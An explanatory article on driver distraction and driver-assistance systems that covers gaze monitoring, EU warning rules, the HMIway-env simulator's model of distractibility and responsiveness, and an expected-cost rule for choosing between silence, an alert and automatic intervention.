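# Driver distraction and response to alerts: when a driver-assistance system should intervene

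## Distraction at the wheel and the ways a car can intervene

A driver-assistance system uses sensors and software to warn the driver of danger or to briefly brake or steer the car to avoid it. Many new cars also monitor the driver, usually with a camera pointed at the driver's face and software that estimates where the driver is looking and whether they are attentive. With both systems, a car can react to a distracted driver before anything goes wrong on the road. Engineers, psychologists and regulators disagree about when it should react and how forcefully.

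The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimates that reading or sending a text takes a driver's eyes off the road for 5 seconds, during which a car at 55 miles an hour (about 90 km/h) travels the length of an American football field. If the car ahead brakes in that time, the driver's own car can do one of three things. It can stay silent, which is the right choice if the driver is about to look up anyway. It can sound an alert, which works only if the driver understands it and brakes in time. Or it can brake by itself, which does not depend on the driver but will startle one who had the situation under control, and perhaps the driver behind.

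### What counts as distraction

NHTSA's *Distracted Driving in 2024* (2026) uses the word distraction only for cases where another activity draws a driver's attention away from what safe driving requires. A driver who is merely tired or upset is inattentive but not distracted. NHTSA's *Distracted Driving* describes three types of distraction: visual (eyes off the road), cognitive (mind off driving) and manual (hands off the wheel). Texting combines all three, while a hands-free call is almost purely cognitive.

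Distractions also differ in whether the driver chose them. Hoekstra-Atwood (2015), in *Driving under Involuntary and Voluntary Distraction*, gives making a phone call as an example of voluntary distraction and overhearing passengers talk as an example of involuntary distraction, and cites an Australian crash study in which 70% of the distractions that contributed to crashes were voluntary. Checking a phone out of compulsion falls somewhere between the two, and a voluntary distraction can quickly become involuntary, as when a driver who is dialing grabs at the phone as it slips.

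Hoekstra-Atwood put 36 drivers in a simulator, where they either worked at their own pace on a task shown on a side screen or had unexpected, irrelevant images appear there. When the car ahead braked, both distractions made drivers slower to lift off the accelerator. Drivers doing the self-paced task compensated by moving to the brake pedal faster, but those shown the unexpected images did not. This was one small simulator study, but it suggests that drivers who choose to look away may already be allowing for the risk, while drivers who are distracted involuntarily may not be.

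According to NHTSA, crashes involving a distracted driver killed 3,208 people in the United States in 2024, 8% of all road deaths, and injured an estimated 315,167. Of the dead, 1,300 were distracted drivers, 413 were their passengers, 856 were in other vehicles, and 639 were pedestrians, cyclists and others outside a vehicle. Because most of the dead were not the distracted drivers, the decision about how much a car should intervene cannot rest only on the driver's own tolerance for risk. Police reports mention phone use in 14% of the fatal distraction crashes, though drivers have reason not to admit it.

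These counts are almost certainly too low. They come from police reports, and some jurisdictions' forms have no field for distraction, so it is recorded only if the officer happens to mention it. NHTSA acknowledges that the death toll does not capture the whole problem, because distraction is hard to detect and document after a crash. A different method, based on observing people during ordinary driving, produced an estimate that distraction was involved in 29% of all US crashes in 2019 and in 10,546 deaths. That is roughly three times the police-based death toll for any year from 2020 to 2024. Neither method measures how many of those people an attentive driver would have saved, since a distracted driver can be in a crash that nobody could have avoided.

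### How a car infers distraction

Because no sensor measures attention directly, monitoring systems usually track the driver's gaze. An infrared camera near the steering wheel films the driver's face by day and night, and software turns each image into a few numbers. In the simulator used for *Gaze-Based Indicators of Driver Cognitive Distraction* (Halin, Deliège and colleagues, 2025), the camera took 60 images a second, and from each image the software calculated the direction of the face, how far the eyes were open and the angle of the gaze. A monitoring system then compares the gaze with a map of the cabin, which separates the windscreen from places such as the driver's lap. If the gaze stays in the wrong place until a set time limit, the car alerts the driver.

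European law now fixes that limit. Since 7 July 2026, every new passenger car and van in the EU has had to carry a distraction warning system (European Commission, *Safer cars, safer roads*, 2026). The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/...* (2023) set out the requirements. The timer starts when the driver looks into a zone more than 30 degrees below eye level, which by default excludes the windscreen, the windows and a margin around them. At 50 km/h or more, the car must warn a driver whose gaze has stayed in that zone for 3.5 seconds; between 20 and 50 km/h, the limit is 6 seconds. Manufacturers may add up to 1.5 seconds in difficult conditions. The driver in the scene above, travelling at 55 miles an hour, would cover about 86 metres before the alert.

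The rule focuses on gaze because activities that take the eyes off the road, such as texting, appear to be the most dangerous, according to findings cited in a preparatory study for the European Commission. But the zone only roughly matches where it is dangerous to look. A driver can keep staring at a billboard through the side window without starting the timer.

Steering also provides evidence of distraction. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021), which deals with drowsiness, describes systems that look for fewer small steering corrections together with more large, fast ones, and for a car that wanders within its lane. Visual distraction has similar effects, including abrupt steering and frequent drifting out of lane. This method needs no camera, but it detects a lapse only after the driving has got worse. It also works poorly in towns, where normal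 driving requires constant steering changes, and provides little information when the car is steering itself.

Both methods miss the driver who looks but does not take in the scene. Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2021), in *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention*, review the evidence that people can look straight at an object and fail to notice it, which psychologists call inattention blindness. This helps to explain a familiar crash at T-junctions, in which a driver looks towards an oncoming motorcycle and pulls out in front of it. Conversely, a driver whose eyes are off the road may still be taking in some of the scene. Experienced drivers can hold their lane with peripheral vision alone, although drivers who rely on it react slowly when the car ahead brakes.

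Halin and colleagues tested how well gaze reveals mental distraction. Their 29 participants drove a simulated route six times, and on half of the drives a voice asked them to add two-digit numbers. The researchers measured the share of gaze that fell in a box around the point where each driver most often looked. The share averaged 73.3% with the sums and 76.1% without them. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a distance from the car ahead, made a larger difference. The share was 75.8% with it on and 71.9% with it off. Drives varied by about 13 percentage points around these averages. The effect of the sums also changed direction within a drive, as gaze narrowed towards the road while people worked on a sum and spread out between sums. A car that used this measure alone to detect mental distraction would misjudge many drivers.

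*EyeCue* (2026) tries to improve detection by combining gaze with video of the scene ahead, on the reasoning that where drivers look means little without knowing what they could see. The European rule lets manufacturers choose whether to detect cognitive distraction, so in practice today's alerts mostly depend on where the driver's eyes are pointing.

### What the car can do about it

An attention reminder is a light with a tone or vibration that comes on when the monitoring system estimates that the driver has looked away for too long, whether or not there is any danger outside. The European rule allows the reminder to grow stronger until the driver looks back. It also lets the driver switch the warnings off, but they turn back on the next time the car starts.

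A forward-collision alert responds to traffic ahead. Radar or a camera tracks the vehicle in front, and software calculates the time to collision, which is the number of seconds until impact if neither vehicle changes speed or course. If the gap is 27 metres and the car is closing it at 9 metres a second, the time to collision is 3 seconds. The alert sounds when this time falls below a set value. A car with no driver monitoring can give such an alert, but it will give the same alert to a driver who is already reaching for the brake as to one who is reading a message.

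Reminders and collision alerts leave the driver in control, but a car can also take control by braking, steering or slowing itself, with or without the driver's agreement. The mildest form of this is a lane-keeping correction, which nudges the car back towards the middle of the lane and is easy for the driver to resist. Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when a collision is close, and the EU now requires new cars and vans to have a version that detects pedestrians and cyclists. If a driver seems unable or unwilling to respond to a series of alerts, the car may make a controlled stop, slowing to a standstill, usually with its hazard lights on. A fixed sequence like this, in which each step is stronger than the last, is called escalation.

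An alert doesn't help if it comes too late or the driver ignores it. Drivers who have heard many needless alerts also tend to respond less to later ones, which is known as alarm fatigue. A car that brakes for a hazard that isn't there endangers the traffic behind it.

### Who must watch the road

How much attention a driver must give the road depends partly on what the car is doing. The engineering body SAE International sets out the standard scale for describing this in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). At Level 0, the driver does all the steering, braking and accelerating. A Level 1 system takes over either the steering or the speed for a sustained period, and a Level 2 system, also called partial automation, takes over both. NHTSA's chart describes the driver's role at all three levels as "you drive, you monitor". At Level 3, the system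 drives in the conditions it is built for, and the driver need only be ready to take over when prompted.

Emergency braking and lane-keeping corrections do not raise a car's level on SAE's driving automation scale, because they act only for a moment before returning full control to the driver. A driver who stops watching the road while using cruise control is still the driver under SAE's definitions.

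Hands-free driving makes it less clear to many people that they still have to supervise the car. DeMattia's *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* describes a system that can change lanes, overtake and take exits by itself at up to 85 miles an hour, and a companion system that drives from door to door in cities. Mercedes classes the door-to-door system as Level 2, so the driver has to supervise it the whole time. In a survey of more than 1,000 transport specialists, covered in Reuters' *Misuse of driver-assistance systems biggest risk to road safety, survey finds* (2026), 30% named misunderstanding or misuse of driver assistance as the leading cause of safety problems, and two-thirds thought that advertising oversold the systems. A brake maker paid for the survey, which measured opinion rather than crashes.

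Level 3 is still rare. NHTSA tells US buyers that every vehicle on sale needs the driver's full attention at all times. Carscoops' *Volkswagen's Level 3 Debuts On Two Cars The West Will Never See* (2026) reports that Volkswagen's first Level 3 cars will not be sold in Western markets. General Motors plans to introduce an eyes-off system on the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*). A driver reading a phone is therefore distracted in nearly every car on the road, however much of the driving the car is doing.

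### Two questions about the driver

Suppose the driver in the opening scene would have looked up unaided after 5 seconds. Under the European rule the alert comes at 3.5 seconds, so the driver could look up at most 1.5 seconds sooner. At 55 miles an hour that is about 37 metres of road, which could be the difference between a hard stop and a crash. A driver who would have looked up after 3 seconds gets no alert, so the system makes no difference. A driver who would have kept reading for 10 seconds could look up as much as 6.5 seconds sooner, if they respond to an alert.

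Whether a car should stay silent, alert the driver or take control depends on how likely the driver is to be distracted and what an alert would change. The likelihood of distraction depends on the driver's distractibility, meaning how readily they become distracted and how slowly their attention returns unaided. The effect of an alert depends on the driver's responsiveness, meaning how much an alert raises the chance that they return their attention to the road when distracted, compared with no alert. The comparison is needed because attention can return without an alert, which is called unaided recovery. A driver who nearly always looks up within a second or two without an alert has low responsiveness, even if they look up promptly after a chime.

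How often drivers get distracted does not necessarily predict how well they respond to alerts, so some researchers model the two separately. A driver who often reaches for the phone may look up at the first alert, while another who seldom looks away may ignore alerts when distracted. Responsiveness is also hard to measure, because nobody can observe the same moment both with and without an alert, and a driver who looks up may still crash.

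There are four competing views of how a car should respond to driver distraction. Supporters of personalised intervention want the car to learn how a particular driver behaves and adjust the timing and type of intervention to match. Others prefer the same limits and alerts in every car, which regulators can test and drivers can learn. Advocates of escalation put less weight on predicting the driver's behaviour. They want the car to alert first, watch what happens, and take control if the driver does not respond. Some researchers would rather keep drivers involved from the start so that their attention has less opportunity to drift, for instance through shared control, in which driver and car act on the steering or pedals at the same time.

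## A model that separates becoming distracted from responding to alerts

In 2022, researchers at the Toyota Research Institute released HMIway-env, a driving simulator that represents a driver's distractibility and responsiveness as separate numbers. HMI stands for human-machine interface, meaning the displays, sounds and controls that connect a driver and a car. The simulator is meant to generate data and train software that adapts its help to the individual driver, according to *HMIway-Env* (2022). Researchers can give a simulated driver any mix of the two tendencies and try thousands of alerts without endangering anyone. But the results depend on the rules its creators wrote for the driver.

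Gopinath, DeCastro and colleagues set out those rules in *HMIway-env* and asked people whether the simulated driving looked distracted. DeCastro, Gopinath and colleagues (2022) used the same rules to create four example drivers in *Learning Latent Traits for Simulated Cooperative Driving Tasks*. The equations in the two papers match, except that γ (gamma) in the first is η (eta) in the second.

### How the simulator works

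HMIway-env extends highway-env, an open-source simulator that shows traffic from above and draws each vehicle as a rectangle. The four example drivers travel through a merge on a three-lane road with up to 20 other vehicles. Five times a second, the simulated driver picks one of five actions: speed up, slow down, keep speed, move left or move right. At the same moment, the car either gives an alert or stays silent. Gopinath and colleagues assume the driver always has full control, so the car cannot brake or steer by itself. Researchers can therefore use the simulator to compare silence with an alert, but not to find out when taking control would be better than either.

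At each step, the simulator first updates the acceptance state, which is 1 while an alert is in effect and 0 otherwise. An alert sets the state to 1 for a fixed number of steps, N, and another alert during that time restarts the count. If N were 10, for example, one alert would stay in effect for two seconds.

Next comes the distraction state, which is 1 for a distracted driver and 0 for an attentive one. It changes at random. When no alert is in effect, an attentive driver becomes distracted with probability β (beta) at each step, and a distracted driver recovers with probability α (alpha). While an alert is in effect, the probabilities are:

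chance of becoming distracted = max(0, β − η)

chance of recovering = min(1, α + η)

The max and min stop the first probability from falling below 0 and the second from rising above 1.

Last, the simulator determines what the car does. If the driver is attentive, the car carries out the action the driver picked. If the driver is distracted, the car repeats its previous action instead. A driver who was keeping speed when they became distracted will keep that speed even if the car ahead is braking, and one who had just chosen to speed up will keep speeding up.

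The numbers β and α describe the driver's distractibility. β is how readily attention lapses, and α is how quickly it returns without an alert. The number η is close to responsiveness, but the two can differ because the chance of recovering cannot exceed 1. For a driver whose α is 0.8, an alert can add at most 0.2, however large η is. In this model, an alert also makes an attentive driver less likely to become distracted while the alert is in effect.

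### Four drivers

DeCastro and colleagues named their example drivers after characters in *The Simpsons*. Lisa and Marge are usually attentive, while Bart and Homer are usually distracted. Marge and Homer are very receptive to alerts, and Lisa and Bart mostly ignore them.

| Driver | β | α | η | Rise in chance of recovering at each step | Share of time distracted without alerts | Share with an alert always in effect |
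|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisa | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 20% | 19% |
| Marge | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 20% | 0% |
| Bart | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 80% | 79% |
| Homer | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 80% | 0% |

The shares in the table follow from the probabilities because, over a long drive, a driver becomes distracted as often as they recover. If s is the share of time spent distracted, then (1 − s) × β = s × α, which gives s = β/(α + β). For Bart, that is 0.8/(0.2 + 0.8), or 80%. If an alert is always in effect, Bart's β falls to 0.79 and α rises to 0.21, so the share is 79%. The same alert reduces Homer's chance of becoming distracted to zero, so once attentive, he stays attentive.

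Bart and Homer are distracted equally often, so a system that measured only distraction would treat them alike, even though constant alerts would remove all of Homer's distraction and almost none of Bart's. Marge is distracted a quarter as often as Homer, but alerts help her far more than they help Bart. A real car could not sound an alert all the time, so these results are the most that alerts could achieve under the model's rules. DeCastro and colleagues also used the four drivers to train software that decides when to alert each one.

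### What an alert does in the model

Gopinath and colleagues write that drivers may ignore an alert, and they illustrate the simulator with a driver who does so and crashes. But in the equations as printed, every alert sets the acceptance state to 1, so the model can represent a driver who ignores alerts only by making η tiny, which gives each alert a very small effect.

That is different from a driver who responds fully to some alerts and not at all to others. Suppose two drivers each have a 20% chance of recovering unaided at each step. One looks up immediately at half of all alerts and ignores the rest, while the other has an η of 0.4. Both have a 60% chance of looking up in the step when an alert sounds. If the alert stays in effect for a second, the driver with an η of 0.4 will have looked up at least once in 99% of cases. The driver who ignores half the alerts will have looked up in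 only 84%, because an ignored alert gives no extra help in later steps. HMIway-env can represent only the driver with an η of 0.4. The 16% of cases in which the other driver hasn't looked up matter most for the decision whether to brake.

The model also leaves out reaction time. The simulator updates the acceptance state before the distraction state, so an alert can restore a driver's attention within the same fifth of a second, and for Homer it always does. When the alert's N steps run out, Homer's chance of becoming distracted jumps from zero back to 80% at the next step. The model has no alarm fatigue, so the tenth alert works as well as the first, although Gopinath and colleagues say that researchers could add fatigue.

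Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, argues that drivers don't recover all at once, because looking at the road, understanding the scene, intending to act and being able to control the vehicle develop at different speeds. In Feng's example, a car approaching roadworks prompts a driver who is watching a film to look ahead. The driver glances up and says they are ready, but they may have understood the situation or may only have done as they were asked. HMIway-env has a single attentive state, so it would count that driver as fully recovered.

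*Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) gives a more detailed model of the moments after a driver takes back control. Its simulated driver has only a partial, noisy view of the road, and the car carries out the driver's steering and braking after a delay. Adding a similar delay to HMIway-env would make its alerts less useful, especially when a collision is only a second or two away.

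### Why the four drivers are a narrow sample

The simulator also represents each driver's level of caution by enlarging the other vehicles as the driver perceives them, so they seem closer and the driver leaves more room. The enlargement factor is 3 for Lisa and Bart and 9 for Marge and Homer.

DeCastro and colleagues assume that cautious drivers want more help, and they make η depend on caution. High or low distractibility, responsiveness and caution could combine in eight ways, but the four drivers cover only half of them. None is a careful driver who ignores alerts, perhaps after hearing too many false ones, or a risk-taker who looks up at every alert, though the equations would allow both. So if Homer crashes less often than Bart, we cannot tell whether the alerts or the larger gaps made the difference.

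Several of the same researchers later tested how people with different temperaments respond to warnings (Sumner, DeCastro and colleagues, 2024, *Personalizing driver safety interfaces via driver cognitive factors inference*). They analysed data from 27 people who drove a simulator with a moving cabin past traffic lights that sometimes turned yellow. On some laps the simulator showed a warning, either stripes across the road or a yellow circle in the driver's view. On average, people drove more slowly on laps with warnings. At yellow lights, though, the warnings tended to slow less impulsive drivers and speed up more impulsive ones. One questionnaire measured how much people seek out fun, and the average score was 11.7. In the fitted statistical model, the warnings slowed drivers who scored below about 12 and sped up those who scored higher.

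If low impulsivity counts as a form of caution, the study gives some support to the link between caution and responsiveness. It also found that some drivers behaved worse with a warning than without one, which HMIway-env was not built to represent. Representing this would require a negative η, but the equations prevent impossible results only when η is positive. If Bart's η were −0.3, the chance of becoming distracted during an alert would be 110%. The evidence is limited because the warnings were about traffic lights, not distraction, and all the participants were either aged 18 to 22 or over 65.

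The values of α and β are also restrictive. For all four drivers they add up to 1, so the chance of being distracted at the next step, a fifth of a second later, doesn't depend on whether the driver is distracted now. When Bart is attentive, his chance of becoming distracted at the next step is 80%. When he is distracted, his chance of recovering is 20%, so his chance of staying distracted is also 80%. Every pair of values for α and β that the two papers list adds up to 1.

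The coin tosses produce very short distractions. A distracted spell lasts 1/α steps on average, which is five steps, or one second, for Bart and Homer, and a quarter of a second for Lisa and Marge. Bart alternates throughout the trip between about a second of distraction and a quarter of a second of attention. Only about one in 200 of Bart's distracted spells lasts at least the 5 seconds that NHTSA gives for reading or sending a text. About 2% would last long enough to trigger the European warning, which comes after 3.5 seconds at higher speeds.

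Smaller values of α and β would produce longer spells of distraction. With α at 0.04 and β at 0.01, a driver would be distracted for 5 seconds at a time on average, and for 20% of the drive, the same as Lisa. But Lisa's η of 0.01, which is meant to describe someone who ignores most alerts, would then cut the chance of becoming distracted from 0.01 to zero, so a permanent alert would prevent all distraction. To work with realistic spells, the model would need separate numbers for preventing distraction and ending it, or an effect that scales with α and β.

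### What a distracted driver does

Repeating the last action is a crude version of what drivers do when they look away. In *A computational model for driver's cognitive state, visual perception and intermittent attention*, Pekkanen, Lappi and colleagues (2018) studied 40 people who followed another vehicle, both in virtual reality and in a real car on a test track. The researchers blocked the participants' view and let them choose when to take a brief look.

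In the model that Pekkanen and colleagues built from this, a driver who cannot see the car ahead still keeps an estimate of their own speed, the distance to that car and the difference in speed. The driver acts on this estimate and continually updates it, but the estimate becomes less certain over time. The driver looks again when they are no longer sure how hard to accelerate or brake. Drivers can therefore go longer without looking when the gap is larger, which is consistent with how the participants behaved.

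This matters for unaided recovery because, according to Pekkanen and colleagues, when a driver looks up depends on what they expect to happen on the road, whereas HMIway-env uses the same α on an empty road as behind a lorry that has started to brake.

The rule also removes the effect of caution during a distraction, when it might help. Caution in HMIway-env influences which action the driver picks, but the simulator ignores that choice while the driver is distracted, so a distracted Homer is no more careful than a distracted Bart. *Modelling Intra-driver Behavioral Adaptation through Risk Sensitivity and Regime Transitions* (2025) describes a car-following model in which caution can still affect a distracted driver. In its worked example, a driver takes a phone call while following another car. A driver who is sensitive to risk slows down and leaves more space, while a risk-taker keeps a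 higher speed and a shorter gap. The example illustrates the model and isn't based on measurements of real drivers.

### What 500 viewers thought of the driving

Gopinath and colleagues tested the simulator by asking 500 people with US driving licences to watch eight short videos of traffic from above and follow a green rectangle. The videos combined low or high caution with four values of β (0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6). Viewers rated the driving on four-point scales, and the table gives the average answers to two of the questions. For safety, 1 means the viewer would feel very safe as a passenger and 4 means not at all safe. For distraction, 1 means the driver does not look distracted and 4 means the driver looks very distracted.

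| Rating | Driver's caution | β = 0 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.4 | β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Low | 2.69 | 1.91 | 3.49 | 3.82 |
| Safety | High | 2.28 | 3.40 | 2.24 | 3.54 |
| Distraction | Low | 2.07 | 1.50 | 3.01 | 3.37 |
| Distraction | High | 1.67 | 3.23 | 3.14 | 3.14 |

Averaged over both levels of caution, the safety and distraction ratings rise with each increase in β. The safety rating goes from 2.5 to 2.7, 2.9 and 3.7. But the individual videos don't follow this pattern closely. Viewers felt safest with a low-caution driver whose β was 0.2, even though another low-caution driver never became distracted. Among the high-caution videos, the one with a β of 0.4 received the best safety rating. Caution made little difference, with average safety ratings of 3.0 for low caution and 2.9 for high.

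A likely reason is that there was only one video for each combination. Distraction in the simulator is random, so a single clip can make a driver with a low β look risky or one with a high β look safe. For example, Gopinath and colleagues found that the driver in the high-caution video with a β of 0.2 left plenty of space but made a lane change that looked risky. Having 500 viewers makes each clip's average rating more precise, but it doesn't make the clip more typical of its settings. Several clips for each combination would have given a better test.

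DeCastro and colleagues describe the results as broadly consistent with what people expect of distracted and cautious driving, and they call for further analysis with more clips. Viewers judged only how the driving looked. They were not driving or responding to alerts, and the videos differed in β and caution but not in η. The study therefore provides no evidence that people respond to alerts as the equations describe, and the values of 0.01 and 1.0 are not based on human data. Estimating η would require data on how drivers behave after receiving alerts.

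### Distraction as a choice

In HMIway-env, the driver becomes distracted at random. But a driver who checks a touchscreen on a straight road and looks up before the next bend is choosing when to look away. *Predicting Lane Keeping Behavior of Visually Distracted Drivers Using Inverse Suboptimal Control* (2016) gives an early model of this choice, in which distracted driving is the best strategy for someone who wants both to drive well and to get something else done.

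Jokinen, Ebel and Kujala (2025), in *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control*, turned the idea into a detailed simulation of a driver looking for an item on a screen in the car. The simulation has three parts, and each learns by trial and error. One drives, one searches the screen, and a supervisor decides where the eyes should go. The driving part loses a point for every tenth of a second the car is off the road, and more points for breaking the speed limit or driving too slowly. The searching part loses points for time spent and gains them for finishing. The supervisor learns to maximize the total, with driving points counting five times as much.

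While the eyes are on the screen, the simulated driver can only estimate where the car is. The uncertainty of that estimate, u, grows with every step:

new u = √(u² + σ_p² + σ_t²)

Here σ_p is the error in predicting the car's movement, and σ_t is the error in the driver's sense of time. If the speed is steady and the driver starts out nearly certain, looking away for four times as long roughly doubles the uncertainty. The driving part learns how this uncertainty affects its score because Jokinen and colleagues blocked its view at random for 0.2 to 5 seconds during training. As uncertainty grows, the score it predicts gets worse, and at some point the supervisor does better by moving the eyes back to the road.

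The model's glances are shorter at high speed, where uncertainty lowers the expected score more, and shorter in bends than on straight roads. With lane centring, which steers the car towards the middle of its lane, the expected score falls more slowly and the glances get longer.

Jokinen and colleagues adjusted the model's error settings to fit a laboratory study in which people drove at 60 or 120 km/h while searching a screen with 6 or 9 items. They then kept the settings fixed and compared the model with 27,676 sequences of touchscreen use from 7,511 real trips in Mercedes test cars. The model explained 97% of the variation in average glance length, but this figure is based on only six averages, covering three speed ranges with and without lane centring. The model's glances were slightly too long with lane centring and slightly too short without it.

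In *How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements?*, Ebel, Berger and colleagues (2022) examined 10,139 touchscreen sequences from Mercedes test cars. Compared with manual driving, the average glance at the screen was 12% longer with adaptive cruise control and 20% longer when the car was also steering. The odds of a glance of more than 2 seconds were 2.7 and 3.6 times as high, respectively. Drivers chose when to switch these systems on, so some of the difference may come from easier traffic that the data did not record. The cars also belonged to the manufacturer's test fleet, whose drivers may not be typical.

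In HMIway-env, only an alert can change the chances of becoming distracted or recovering. If automation made Bart's distracted spells 20% longer, α would have to fall from 0.2 to about 0.17, and Bart would be distracted for 83% of the drive instead of 80%. The same change would raise Lisa's share from 20% to 23%. A researcher would have to enter these changes by hand, whereas Jokinen and colleagues' model produces longer glances by itself when lane centring is on.

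The touchscreen data also show that distraction happens on two timescales. The median sequence lasted 11.38 seconds and included five touches, but drivers usually look back and forth between the screen and the road during that time. Bart's one-second spells are plausible as single glances. An alert may interrupt a glance without ending the longer activity, but HMIway-env has no state for that activity, so it cannot distinguish a driver who has finished with the screen from one who has looked up briefly and is about to go back to it.

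The road in the 2025 model has no other traffic, so the driver never has to react to a car braking ahead. The model also has no alerts, so it has no measure of responsiveness. It describes only voluntary distraction, and random lapses like those in HMIway-env may describe involuntary distraction better.

In a model of drivers' choices that includes alerts, responsiveness would probably depend on the information an alert gives. A driver who has already judged that a straight, empty road is safe enough for a quick look at the screen learns little from a reminder to watch the road. An alert about a car braking ahead gives the same driver new information and a strong reason to look up.

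## How the two tendencies decide between silence, an alert and taking control

HMIway-env can compare only silence and an alert. Including taking control as a third option means weighing a crash against a needless alert and a needless touch of the brakes. The usual method is to assign each outcome a penalty, multiply it by the outcome's probability, and choose the option with the lowest total.

### The expected-cost rule

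Suppose a car makes this choice every few seconds, using six numbers:

- p is the chance that the driver is distracted.
- h is the chance of a hazard that the driver must deal with.
- r is the chance that an alert brings a distracted driver back in time.
- L is the loss in a crash.
- w is the cost of an alert, mainly annoyance.
- k is the cost of taking control, including errors such as braking for a hazard that isn't there.

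The rule needs a simplification, which is that an attentive driver copes with every hazard and a distracted driver copes with none, unless an alert works in time. The expected costs are then:

silence = p × h × L

alert = p × h × (1 − r) × L + w

taking control = k

If the system stays silent, a crash requires both a distracted driver and a hazard. If it gives an alert, a crash also requires the alert to fail, but every alert adds the loss w. The loss from taking control does not depend on p or r, because the car's braking does not depend on the driver.

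The table applies the rule to the four example drivers from HMIway-env, with L = 1000, w = 1 and k = 5. All the figures are illustrative. Each value of p is the share of time a driver spends distracted without alerts. An r of 0.9 represents a driver who usually heeds alerts, and an r of 0.01 represents one who almost never does. Taking control always has a penalty of 5.

| Driver | p | r | Silence (h = 0.01) | Alert (h = 0.01) | Cheapest option | Silence (h = 0.05) | Alert (h = 0.05) | Cheapest option |
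|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homer | 0.8 | 0.9 | 8 | 1.8 | Alert | 40 | 5 | Alert or taking control |
| Marge | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2 | 1.2 | Alert | 10 | 2 | Alert |
| Bart | 0.8 | 0.01 | 8 | 8.9 | Taking control | 40 | 40.6 | Taking control |
| Lisa | 0.2 | 0.01 | 2 | 3 | Silence | 10 | 10.9 | Taking control |

A higher p strengthens the case for intervening, and r mostly determines whether the car should alert the driver or take control. Homer and Bart are distracted equally often, but the car should alert Homer and take control from Bart. Lisa is attentive enough that the car should stay silent when h is 0.01. When h rises to 0.05, silence becomes too risky and an alert would still be useless, so the car should take control.

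An alert can be the best option only if r is greater than w/k, which is 0.2 here. It is better than silence when p × h × L is more than w/r, and better than taking control when p × h × L is less than (k − w)/(1 − r). For Homer and Marge, an alert is therefore best when p × h × L is between about 1.1 and 40. For Bart and Lisa there is no such range, and the car should go straight from silence to taking control when p × h × L reaches 5. Because r also affects when the car steps in, it should alert Marge once h passes about 0.006 but leave Lisa alone until h reaches 0.025.

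The results also depend on k. When h is 0.01, 99 of every 100 interventions would happen when there was no hazard, so a k of 5 is plausible only for something mild, such as easing off the accelerator. If k were 100, which might suit hard braking, the car should not take control from Bart until h reached 0.125.

Because the simplification rules out unaided recovery, r in the table equals responsiveness. If distracted drivers recover unaided in time with probability u, the expected loss from silence falls to p × h × (1 − u) × L, and r becomes the amount by which an alert raises the probability of recovery above u. In HMIway-env, Marge has an 80% chance of recovering unaided at each step. If u is 0.8, the expected loss is 0.4 from silence and at least 1 from an alert, so the car should stay silent.

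### Earlier versions of the rule

Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes an earlier three-way choice in LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar. It calculated the two thresholds between these options from the value of each outcome. The choice depended on a single probability because the value of asking was the same for everyone unless users changed the settings. The driving rule adds r, so it can treat two equally distracted drivers differently.

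*Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) analyses a car that can misjudge both the road and the driver. Suppose the car ahead brakes hard and the driver does nothing. A warning prevents a crash only if the car recognises the danger, the car notices that the driver isn't braking, and the driver acts on the warning. Automatic braking needs only the first two conditions, so it prevents more crashes whenever drivers ignore some warnings. The chance of a false alarm is the same for both, but unnecessary braking does more harm than an unnecessary warning because the vehicle behind may run into the car. The paper compares probabilities without weighing how harmful each outcome is, so it doesn't establish when the extra protection is worth the false alarms.

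They also describe simulator experiments in which drivers readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake, but were less willing to let the car block a lane change they wanted to make. This suggests that k is higher when the car overrides a driver's choice than when it makes up for a lapse.

### Why the numbers change from moment to moment

Driver monitoring helps a car estimate p. But *Driver-WM* (2026), which presents a model that predicts drivers' movements, argues that monitoring cannot show how a driver will respond to the car's next manoeuvre.

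Responsiveness also depends on how much time is left. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, studied how people respond to suggestions from an automated car. They asked 315 people how much they would gain or lose in situations such as overtaking or avoiding a collision. Two groups of 54 then made these choices in a simulator. With more than 3.5 seconds to decide, people came close to the best choice by their own values. With less time, they tended to avoid the collision whatever the car suggested. A hurried driver who brakes after an alert might therefore have braked without it, although these participants were waiting for a suggestion and were not distracted.

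As a hazard gets closer, h rises and r falls. Suppose that several seconds before a possible crash, h is 0.05 and Marge's r is 0.9. An alert is then the best option, with an expected loss of 2. One second before, h might be 0.5 and r only 0.2, because she has little time to react. The expected loss is then 81 for an alert and still 5 for taking control. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that waiting for more information to reduce false alarms also leaves the driver less time to act. The delay affects automatic braking less.

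### When today's alert changes tomorrow's response

The rule treats each decision as a one-off, but an alert can change how a driver responds to later ones. Suppose each alert lowers r by 0.001 for the next 500 alerts, all at the same level of danger. For Marge, this adds 500 × 0.001 × 2, or 1, to the cost of an alert today, for a total of 2.2, so silence now has the lower cost. For Homer, it adds 4, for a total of 5.8, so taking control has the lower cost, provided that he doesn't start relying on the car to act for him. These sums assume that the car will keep giving alerts, because a lower r does no harm if it never gives another. In practice, the effect on later responses favours saving alerts for more dangerous moments.

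*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) separates the immediate effect of advice from the change that comes with habituation. In its example of alert fatigue, following the advice remains just as useful, but people follow it less often. For a driver, this means that r falls while the benefit of looking up stays the same. A trial that gives each driver only a few alerts would miss this decline and make alerts look better than they are.

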